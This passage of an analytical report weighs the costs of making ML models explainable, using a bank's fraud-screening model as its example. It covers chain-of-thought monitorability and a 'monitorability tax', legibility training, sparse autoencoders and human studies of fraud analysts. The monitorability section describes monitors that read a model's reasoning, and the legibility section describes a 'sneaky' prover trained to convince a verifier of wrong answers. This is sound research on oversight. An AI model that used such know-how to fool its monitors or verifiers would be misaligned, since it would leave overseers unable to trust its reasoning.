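It is also hard to say how much of the computing time counts as explanation overhead. A verdict might take five tokens and the reasoning a thousand. Nearly all of those thousand tokens are overhead if the verdict would have been just as good without them, but the explanation adds almost no computing time if the bank needs the reasoning for accuracy anyway.

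### Reasoning that suits the reader

The reasoning text that is most useful for training a model may be hard for people to understand. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared four kinds of text for training language models: DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning, summaries of it, explanations of it written afterwards, and correct steps generated by an algorithm. Training on R1's reasoning gave the highest accuracy, but people rated that text the least comprehensible and the most demanding to read. They rated the algorithm's steps the most interpretable, but training on those steps improved accuracy the least. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) describes user studies of the same four kinds of text, with 25 participants for each. The results are participants' ratings, so they don't establish how well people understood the text.

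DeepSeek-R1 tended to mix languages in its reasoning during training, so its developers added a reward for keeping to one. In a test on a smaller model, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this reward left performance about the same on mathematics and made it slightly worse on coding.

Prompting a model to reason in the user's language can make it less accurate. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) reports this loss, and *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), a review of work on the trade-off, reports that it is greatest for languages with fewer resources. An analyst who reads only Swahili might therefore have to accept a less accurate model than one who reads English. The review cites culturally grounded tasks as an exception, because reasoning in the input language helped there.

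### The monitorability tax

A developer can also use more computing power to get readable reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behavior, such as whether the model relied on a hint. The monitor is another language model, which may read the chain of thought, the actions and the answer. The researchers built 13 evaluations covering 24 environments.

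The score, called g-mean² (the squared geometric mean), multiplies the rate at which the monitor flags cases that have the property by the rate at which it clears cases that don't. Rates of 0.9 and 0.8 give a score of 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because its second rate is zero.

To see how model size affects the score, the researchers did the following:

1. They trained a family of models on general text, with the largest using about 100 times as much computing power as the smallest.
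2. They gave all the models further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks.
3. They ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how long it reasons.
4. They compared the models' monitorability at equal capability, meaning the same average pass rate on three standard tests of science, mathematics and programming.

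A smaller model that reasoned for longer could perform as well as a larger model that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. However, the smaller model needed more computing power per answer. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax".

A smaller model can be more expensive to run than a larger one if it writes more tokens. Producing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 100 trillion operations to write 500 tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters uses about 160 trillion, or 60% more, to write 8,000 tokens. These figures are illustrative and leave out the extra computation needed to handle longer texts.

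OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of capability. Instead of switching to the smaller model, the bank could use the extra computing power to let the large model reason for longer. The large model would then be slightly more capable than the small one but harder to monitor. So the tax is extra computation if the bank compares the small model with the large one at low effort, and a small loss of capability if both use the same amount of computation.

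*Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 ICML paper, reports the same trade-off, but its evidence has gaps. The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model didn't fit the trend. They tested capability on tasks similar to those used in training and didn't consider waiting time, which matters in uses such as serving customers at a till.

The bank might not need to incur the tax for every payment. In preliminary tests, asking a model follow-up questions after it had answered, and showing the monitor the new reasoning, also improved monitorability. The bank could ask these questions only about payments it holds, just as it computes SHAP values only for those.

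### The legibility tax

Training can make a model's solutions easier to check, but this may make them less accurate. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues studied this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family solely to produce correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging whether the solutions were correct.

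The researchers then alternated between training a small model, the verifier, to recognize correct solutions and training a larger model, the prover, to convince it. The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier of correct solutions in its "helpful" role and of incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The next verifier trained on both kinds of solutions, so it became harder to fool.

After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as they judged solutions from the model before either kind of training. The prover was more accurate than that earlier model but less accurate than the one trained only for correctness. This shortfall is the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at about 20 points, with 60% accuracy instead of 80%.

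Some of the gap may come from the training method rather than from legibility itself. The same network was trained both to give right answers, as the helpful prover, and to give wrong ones. Its accuracy as the helpful prover fell at the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning to produce wrong answers interfered with producing right ones. The verifier's size also mattered. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and when it was 10,000 times smaller, training became unstable.

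The prover also had to work out its answer in the same text that it showed to the verifier. Kim and Lee instead train one model, the solver, only for correctness, and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, even when it is wrong.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
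| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained by a method like Kirchner and colleagues' | 22.3% |

The translator reduces accuracy by only 0.1 points, or one problem. This largely follows from the design, because a translator that always kept the answer couldn't change the accuracy. Kim and Lee didn't run the harder test of whether people can check the rewritten solutions, though they observed that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured.

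The translation is a post-hoc explanation. Kim and Lee call it faithful when its answer matches the solver's, which is a weaker requirement than the definition given earlier. A translator could give a neat proof that has nothing to do with how the solver found the answer. That may be acceptable in mathematics, where a reader mainly wants to know whether the proof works, but a customer asking why the bank blocked a card wants the actual reason. The bank would also have to train and run a second model.

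Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, reward a single model for reasoning that other models can follow. They cut off its reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% and have three other models, called listeners, continue from each point. The reward increases with the number of listeners' answers that match the original. Training requires generating nine continuations for each response scored, but none are needed afterwards.

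The full method, REMUL, adds a separate round of training on correct answers that doesn't directly train the model's reasoning. The accuracy figures below are averages over four reasoning tests. The last column shows the average clarity rating, out of 100, that another language model gave Qwen3's reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy, Qwen3 | Accuracy, Phi-4 | Clarity, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 51.5% | 93.2 |
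| Reasoning others can follow | 48.1% | 49.3% | 94.7 |
| Both aims in one reward | 49.8% | 50.6% | 93.2 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 53.0% | 94.1 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 54.6% | 91.1 |

Sivakumaran and colleagues emphasize that REMUL improves on the original model in both accuracy and clarity, but it is still less accurate than a model trained only for correctness. This gap, the legibility tax, is 1.0 point on Qwen3 and 1.6 on Phi-4. Both figures are much smaller than the 20 points in the 2024 study, though the models and tasks are different. One of the four tests has only 120 questions, so small differences on it mean little.

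These studies measure different things, so no single figure for the legibility tax would cover them all. Kirchner and colleagues timed people, while Sivakumaran and colleagues used a model's ratings. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers define legibility inconsistently. Differences in measurement may also help explain why OpenAI found no material loss of monitorability in two large reinforcement-learning runs, even though training for correctness had made solutions unreadable in 2024. A language model with plenty of time may follow text that a person can't judge in 45 seconds.

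### Reading activations and replacing them

Researchers can also look for explanations inside the network. As a language model processes text, each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that the next layer uses. Recording these activations doesn't change the model's output, but they are hard to interpret because one number may contribute to many unrelated patterns.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites these lists in a more readable form. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used at OpenAI, it computes

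z = TopK(W₁(x − b)) and x̂ = W₂z + b.

Here x is the list of activations, W₁, W₂ and b are learned parameters, and TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The list z is much longer than x but nearly all zeros, and a person can often recognize what its nonzero entries respond to, such as a phrase or a topic. The reconstruction x̂ is the autoencoder's approximation of x from those few entries.

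If the researchers compute z separately and leave x in place, the language model's output stays the same, as it does with Grad-CAM. If they replace x with x̂, the later layers receive an approximation and the model's predictions get worse. The reconstruction cost is the resulting increase in the model's loss.

Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million hidden units on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. When they replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

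The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on another common measure, which compares the increase in loss from the substitution with the increase from setting all the activations at that layer to zero. Suppose the normal loss is 2.0 and zeroing the activations raises it to 10.0. A score of 98.2% means that the reconstruction avoids 98.2% of that increase of 8.0, so the loss is 2.0 + 0.018 × 8.0 = 2.144. The score looks excellent because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much, so Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison with training compute.

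A bank that only reads z doesn't lose accuracy, because it has no reason to run the damaged model. The drop in performance from reconstruction still matters to the bank, because it measures how much useful information is missing from the readable version. An analyst could study every entry in z and still miss something the model used.

Later methods have reduced the increase in loss that autoencoders cause. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained autoencoders on the language model's activations as usual, then on both its activations and its predictions for the last 25 million tokens. This cut the increase by 20% to 50%, with little extra computation. Scores on other tests of the autoencoders were mixed, so a better reconstruction wasn't always more useful. In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026), a design that varies the number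 of active entries also reduced the loss on GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model than GPT-4.

These methods change only the autoencoder. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead retrains the language model slightly so that it works better with the reconstruction. This reduced the increase in loss by 30% to 55%. But retraining produces a different language model, so explanations of it don't necessarily apply to the original, and the bank would have to measure the new model's accuracy again.

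### Training with mostly zero weights

Developers could avoid needing a reconstruction by training a model that is easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models, and its weights are the parameters that connect its parts. After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each part had only a few connections to trace.

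Researchers trained sparse and ordinary language models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a piece of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task with every other part fixed at its average activation. At the same overall loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ordinary model's.

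The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One part detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. The model then copies that record to the end of the text and uses it to choose the closing mark. When the researchers removed only the circuits, performance on the tasks fell sharply.

Tracing a circuit can also help predict a model's errors. The researchers found that one model judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake, and it did. Ordinary models of similar capability made the same mistake.

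Making a model sparser without making it larger reduces its capability. A developer can compensate with a larger model, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues expect better methods to reduce this gap but think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. They also struggled to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

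A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reported that sparse models still had the same limit on size and needed substantially more computing. They also aren't fully readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have understandable functions individually, which was not the case in ordinary models.

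Training sparse models, in which many weights are zero, doesn't always take a lot of computation. The sparse models in *When Data Is Scarce* (2026), whose level of sparsity was chosen for efficiency rather than readability, matched ordinary models' accuracy with about an eighth to a tenth of the training operations when data were limited. The OpenAI work may therefore have needed so much computation because of its extreme sparsity and its training method.

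The researchers also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one without changing it. They trained the sparse model alongside the finished ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they altered the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated that change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test showed a weaker effect. The ordinary model keeps its accuracy, but training the sparse one is an added expense.

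### Concepts built into a larger model

A less drastic approach is to restrict only the model's last step. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, argues that recent designs of this general kind may be able to combine transparency with scale. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues provide the largest test among the studies here, evaluating Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. They work at Guide Labs, which built the model.

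Steerling-8B resembles the concept bottleneck models described earlier. Just before it chooses a token, it represents its activations as

named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

The score for each possible token is the sum of contributions from these parts, so the software can calculate exactly how much each concept added. The module that handles the over 33,000 named concepts accounts for about 4% of the model's parameters.

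The researchers trained smaller models with and without this module, on computing budgets that varied by a factor of about 1,000. They conclude that the module adds a small, fixed overhead that doesn't grow with scale. In their fitted curves for models that write one token at a time, however, loss fell in proportion to (computing power)^−0.060 without the module and (computing power)^−0.070 with it. With each tenfold increase in computing power, the loss of the models with the module therefore fell by about 2% relative to the others.

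That would make the cost shrink with scale, but Madsen and colleagues warn that the smallest models distort the result. In a model with ten million other parameters, the module makes up about 89% of all parameters, which puts small models at a disadvantage that disappears at larger sizes. The experiment is good evidence that the cost didn't grow over the range they tested, but weaker evidence about much larger models.

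Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison doesn't isolate the module's effect, because the other models also differ in training data and design. Comparing Steerling-8B with a version trained the same way but without the module would have measured that effect directly.

The model also has about three unnamed concepts for every named one, and the unnamed ones act like the side channels in smaller concept models. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to the model's predictions, but that figure includes the unnamed concepts. It doesn't measure how much accuracy the model would lose if it relied on the named concepts alone, which matters most to an analyst who has to read the explanation.

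## Whether explanations make people's decisions more accurate

So far, this report has covered losses in the model's own performance. But the analyst makes the final decision on every held payment, so customers depend on the combined accuracy of the model and the analyst. An explanation can raise or lower that combined accuracy by changing what the analyst does, even if it leaves every score unchanged.

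Suppose two equally skilled analysts review the same 120 payments that model A held. One sees only the scores, while the other also sees SHAP explanations.

| | Frauds blocked | Genuine payments blocked | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80 | 40 | 66.7% | 80% | 94.0% |
| Analyst with scores | 72 | 10 | 87.8% | 72% | 96.2% |
| Analyst with scores and explanations | 78 | 25 | 75.7% | 78% | 95.3% |

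In this example the explanations made the second analyst readier to agree with the model, so recall rose while precision and accuracy fell. (Neither analyst could bring recall above 80%, because they never saw the 20 frauds that the model missed.)

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The explanations raised over-reliance from 10 payments to 25 and cut under-reliance from eight to two. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes over-reliance as the most frequent error in experiments of this kind. Researchers usually hope for complementary performance, where the person and the model together do better than either alone.

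The joint performance of a person and a model is a separate measure from whether the person trusts, likes or understands an explanation. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 user studies, of which only about 20 measured joint performance. Two of the most realistic experiments are about fraud.

### The first fraud-review experiment

Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, worked with three professional fraud analysts, using real payments to an online retailer and the retailer's own model, a variant of a random forest. The payments all had middling scores, the range in which the retailer relies on people. The researchers chose the sample so that half the payments were fraudulent.

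The analysts first reviewed 200 payments with only the payment data, then 200 with the model's score added, then 300 with each of three explanation methods. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. TreeInterpreter is another feature-attribution method for tree-based models.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Recall | Genuine payments blocked | Seconds per payment |
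|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

The analysts were most accurate with the data alone. Adding the model's score made them faster but reduced their accuracy to barely above chance. Adding explanations as well seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy.

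These differences are uncertain. The drop from 62% to 51% had a p-value of 0.08, which is significant only because the researchers set their threshold at 0.10. The improvement from adding explanations to the score wasn't significant even at that threshold. The stages also came in a fixed order, so the analysts may have become faster partly through practice.

### The redesigned experiment

A group that included several of the same researchers repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and retailer (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning Methods*). They changed the parts that had differed from the analysts' normal work, keeping the real fraud rate of 15% among reviewed payments and letting analysts escalate doubtful payments to a senior colleague. They used 500 payments for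 each condition.

They also added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed features picked at random, and the other listed useless features, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp. If fake explanations work as well as real ones, any benefit from the real ones doesn't come from their content.

Their main measure was the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would lose:

(0.8 × value of blocked genuine payments + 3 × value of missed frauds) / (4 × value of all genuine payments).

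Under this formula, blocking a genuine payment of €100 costs €80. The block carries a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer's future purchases, which the researchers value at €300. Missing a €100 fraud costs €300, including fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. The researchers estimated these weights partly by consulting the analysts after the experiment.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Revenue lost | Seconds per payment |
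|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 30.7% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 42.0% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 37.0% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 43.3% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With useless features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 36.5% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

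This time, the score raised accuracy by 5.6 points, because the analysts blocked fewer genuine payments. It also cut the average time by 28 seconds. The times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated payment. Analysts escalated 5.9% of payments with the data alone and 2.2% with the score, and that difference accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds.

Adding explanations to the score didn't significantly change accuracy, recall, precision or revenue. It made the analysts slower, significantly so for TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. They did about as well with random features as with real explanations, so the content of the explanations doesn't seem to have helped them. They could tell the difference, since they rated the information as much worse when the features were random or useless. They were sure of their decisions more often with real explanations (27% to 36% of the time, depending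 on the method) than with the score alone (24%), but they didn't escalate fewer payments.

Accuracy is a poor measure of performance in this experiment. An analyst who approved every payment would be 85% accurate, which is more accurate than analysts were in any condition. The LIME condition had the highest accuracy in the table but also the largest loss of revenue.

The fall in recall from 49% to about 39% would matter to a bank if it were real, but it could be due to chance. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the fall amounts to about eight frauds. Even with the three real methods pooled, a 95% interval for the fall runs from roughly −3 to +23 points. Recall was also low with the fake explanations. The analysts blocked 12% to 16% of payments in the later stages, compared with 17% with the score alone, but because the stages came in a fixed order, it is impossible to tell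 whether explanations caused this.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement is an arithmetic effect of the fraud rate. Suppose the analysts in the first experiment had caught the same share of frauds and blocked the same share of genuine payments, but only 15% of the payments had been fraudulent.

| What the analysts saw | First experiment | Same rates, 15% fraud | Second experiment |
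|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |

In the first experiment, analysts with explanations caught fewer frauds than analysts with only the data, but they also blocked fewer genuine payments. When 85% of payments are genuine, blocking fewer of them matters more, so the same decisions make the analysts with explanations more accurate. The claim that analysts do best with only the data therefore depends on an artificial fraud rate.

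The recalculation doesn't explain why the score lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect few frauds judge badly when half the payments are fraudulent. The difference could also be due to chance, because the first experiment had only about 100 genuine payments in each of its first two stages. The option to escalate is an unlikely cause, because the researchers counted escalated payments as correctly decided, which would have favored the data-only stage, where analysts escalated most. The two experiments differed in too many ways for anyone to identify the cause from them.

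The two experiments agree more about explanations than their summaries suggest. Neither gives good evidence that LIME or SHAP improves fraud analysts' decisions once they have the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues say the earlier study found that explanations significantly improved accuracy, but Jesus and colleagues, who ran that study, reported that the gain over the score alone wasn't significant. Both experiments tested only three people, though they were all the company's fraud analysts, and neither gave them feedback that might have taught them to use the explanations better.

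### The average across studies

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a University of Bamberg meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies measured how often people classified cases correctly. Haag excluded studies in which the same people worked under several conditions, so both fraud experiments were ineligible.

The studies used different tasks, so Haag divided each difference in accuracy by the standard deviation between people. If that standard deviation were 15 percentage points, an effect of 0.1 would be 1.5 points.

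| Comparison | Pooled effect | 95% interval | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 4,589 |
| Prediction and explanation against prediction alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 7,706 |

Only the second comparison measures the effect of the explanation alone. With the same standard deviation of 15 points, explanations added about 1.4 points of accuracy, while a prediction and explanation together added about eight. Comparing explained predictions with no help at all therefore overstates the benefit of explanations, because most of the gain comes from the predictions.

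Even the pooled effect of 0.09 may be too high, because studies with a higher risk of bias found larger effects. Haag rated this risk for each study. It rises if, for example, researchers drop many participants from the analysis or don't describe how they assigned people to groups. The effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

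The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11 and explanations by example 0.07. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the prediction, had an effect of −0.02. Only the effect of feature attributions differs significantly from zero, but this isn't a reason to prefer them, because the three effects don't differ significantly from one another.

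Most of the explanations tested seem to have made little difference. A small average could also result from large gains in some studies offsetting large losses in others, but when Haag removed the five most unusual results, the average stayed at about 0.10 and the remaining results varied little more than chance would produce. It would be interesting to know what the exceptions have in common.

### Checking the answer

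*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In its clearest example, a model answers that a maze has a path to the exit, and a person has to decide whether that is right. Without an explanation, the person can only trust the model or solve the maze. If the model highlights its path, the person can check whether the path crosses a wall, which takes far less time than solving the maze. If it does cross a wall, another path may still exist, but the person knows not to accept the answer without further checking.

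A feature attribution for a held payment might show that the customer's new phone added 0.30 to the score. The analyst can confirm that the phone is new, but many honest customers buy new phones, so this doesn't establish whether the payment is fraudulent. A note that the delivery address appeared in three confirmed frauds last week would be more useful, because the analyst could look up those cases. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to this kind of decision. SHAP could describe the model perfectly and still leave the analyst unable to tell whether the model is right. Faithfulness matters more to a developer looking for faults in the model. In interviews after the second experiment, the fraud analysts asked for explanations they could easily check against the rest of the data.

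Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let the person verify the model's answer. In all five cases where it did, the person and model together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24, including the first fraud experiment, the pair did not. In the remaining three, the pair outperformed either alone, but it also did so without explanations. The pattern is striking, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because the results were already public when Fok and Weld sorted them and deciding whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgment.

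Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of checking a model's answer against the benefit of being right, and accept the answer when checking isn't worth it. They tested predictions from this idea in five maze experiments with 731 people. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the mazes were hard but didn't change it when they were easy, because solving an easy maze was about as quick as checking the explanation. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers made the explanations easier to follow or paid more for correct answers.

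This adds a condition to Fok and Weld's theory, that a checkable explanation helps only if checking it takes less time than doing the task. The condition may help explain the fraud results, since analysts took only about a minute per payment and an explanation could save them little time. But mazes are an unusually favorable case, because anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall.

### Raising confidence without improving decisions

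An explanation can also make people surer of an answer without helping them judge it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the two effects by revealing information in stages. Twenty-seven students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the model's answer, then an explanation, and could change their own answer each time.

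| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the model's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the model's answer made people more accurate but not more confident. The explanation raised only their confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports a similar result from Steyvers and colleagues, who tested 301 people. Longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

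Explanations helped a great deal on a different task. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. The model answered six correctly. Students who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its written explanations got 72.5%, better than the model's own 60%. The students who saw explanations accepted more of the model's correct answers (89.2% versus 62.5%) and replaced more of its wrong answers with the right one (47.5% versus 27.5%).

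A plausible reason, based on the theory of verification, is that a student can check a written argument against its passage and notice a step that doesn't follow, while a verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to check. However, Fok and Weld classed an earlier study's written explanations of logic questions as not allowing verification. When Cohen and colleagues reused that study's expert-written explanations, students who saw them scored only 55.5%. The quality of the particular explanation may therefore matter as much as the kind of task. The puzzle and logic experiments also used different models, and each logic condition had only 20 students.

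In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried to give people answers they couldn't check themselves. They showed five groups of 25 high-school graduates science and mathematics problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
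|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell the difference. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so people who saw it judged as accurately as those who saw both sides. People who saw both sides accepted wrong answers least often, seven points less than people shown no explanation. With about 100 judgments of wrong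 answers per group, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that explanations persuade. It reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. Links to sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, which let them catch the mistake without knowing the subject. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and a more capable model might produce fewer contradictions.

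People may also check less once they have an explanation. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use a model's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents behind the verdict with a click. Of the people without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had explanations. But the explanations didn't significantly change how often people used wrong verdicts, which was 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the model's uncertainty.

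## Whether end users understand explanations, and why few studies test it

When an explanation doesn't improve people's decisions, it may contain nothing they can use, or they may have misread it. Suppose a SHAP explanation of a held payment lists −0.05 beside the customer's long history. This means the history lowered the model's score slightly, but an analyst could take the minus sign as a mark against the customer. A more faithful explanation wouldn't help that analyst. To find such misreadings, researchers have to measure comprehensibility, or whether the intended reader can understand an explanation and use it correctly.

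### Size, ratings and tests

The easiest way to estimate how understandable an explanation is is to count the leaves in a tree, the rules in a list or the features in an explanation. The seven-element limit in the 90-dataset benchmark is an example. Size is a reasonable first guess, since earlier research found that people understand complex models less well. But it doesn't account for what the reader knows. A tree with only three questions about triglycerides is small, but it means little to someone who doesn't know what triglycerides are.

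Researchers can also ask people to rate how clear an explanation is, usually on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. These ratings measure how well people think they understand the explanation, which may differ from how well they actually understand it.

To test whether an analyst understands an explanation, the bank could ask questions that have right answers. It could show the analyst a payment and ask whether the model will hold it, or which change would make the model release it. It could also ask the analyst to find the payments that the model held for a bad reason.

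An analyst can score well on a test without understanding the explanations. Model A holds 12% of payments, so an analyst who always answered "released" would be right 88% of the time. If the model held half of the payments in the test, the same strategy would score 50%. The explanation can also reveal the answer, because SHAP contributions that bring the score to 0.87 show that the bank held the payment. The bank could avoid this by letting analysts study explanations of some payments and then asking them about others.

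### Ratings by medical students

Herm and colleagues compared five algorithms on accuracy and on how medical students rated their explanations. One dataset described 303 heart patients by 13 features, and the other contained 3,762 brain scans with and without tumors. One group of 100 students rated the explanations for the heart data, and a different group of 101 rated those for the scans. Each student saw whatever explanation an algorithm naturally provides, such as a tree diagram or a list of weights, and rated it from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high).

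| Algorithm | Accuracy, heart | Median rating, heart | Accuracy, brain | Median rating, brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63.4% | 4 | 44.5% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 73.9% | 6 | 58.0% | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82.3% | 3.5 | 65.7% | 3 |
| Random forest | 77.5% | 5 | 66.0% | 4 |
| Deep neural network | 84.4% | 2 | 89.5% | 2 |

Accuracy didn't rise steadily as ratings fell. Linear regression was the least accurate algorithm on both datasets, but its ratings were only middling. On the heart data, it was significantly less accurate than the other four, which didn't differ significantly from one another. With only 303 patients, though, a real difference of several points could easily go undetected. On the scans, the neural network beat the next best algorithm by more than 23 points, which fits the earlier point that simple models struggle with raw pixels.

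The ratings are harder to interpret. The students rated the neural network 2, but they had no explanation of it to judge. They also didn't see all 100 trees in the random forest, which may be why they rated it almost as highly as a single tree.

The students also didn't know how accurate the models were, and they could rate an explanation highly even when its model was nearly useless. On the brain scans, a model that always answered "no tumor" would have been right 55.3% of the time. The decision tree barely beat that, and linear regression did worse, but the tree's explanation still tied for the highest rating.

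In a second experiment, Herm and colleagues asked 98 students to rate several explanations of the same neural network's predictions for brain scans.

| Explanation | Median rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Areas that the model relies on in general | 3 |
| How changing the scan would change the prediction | 4 |
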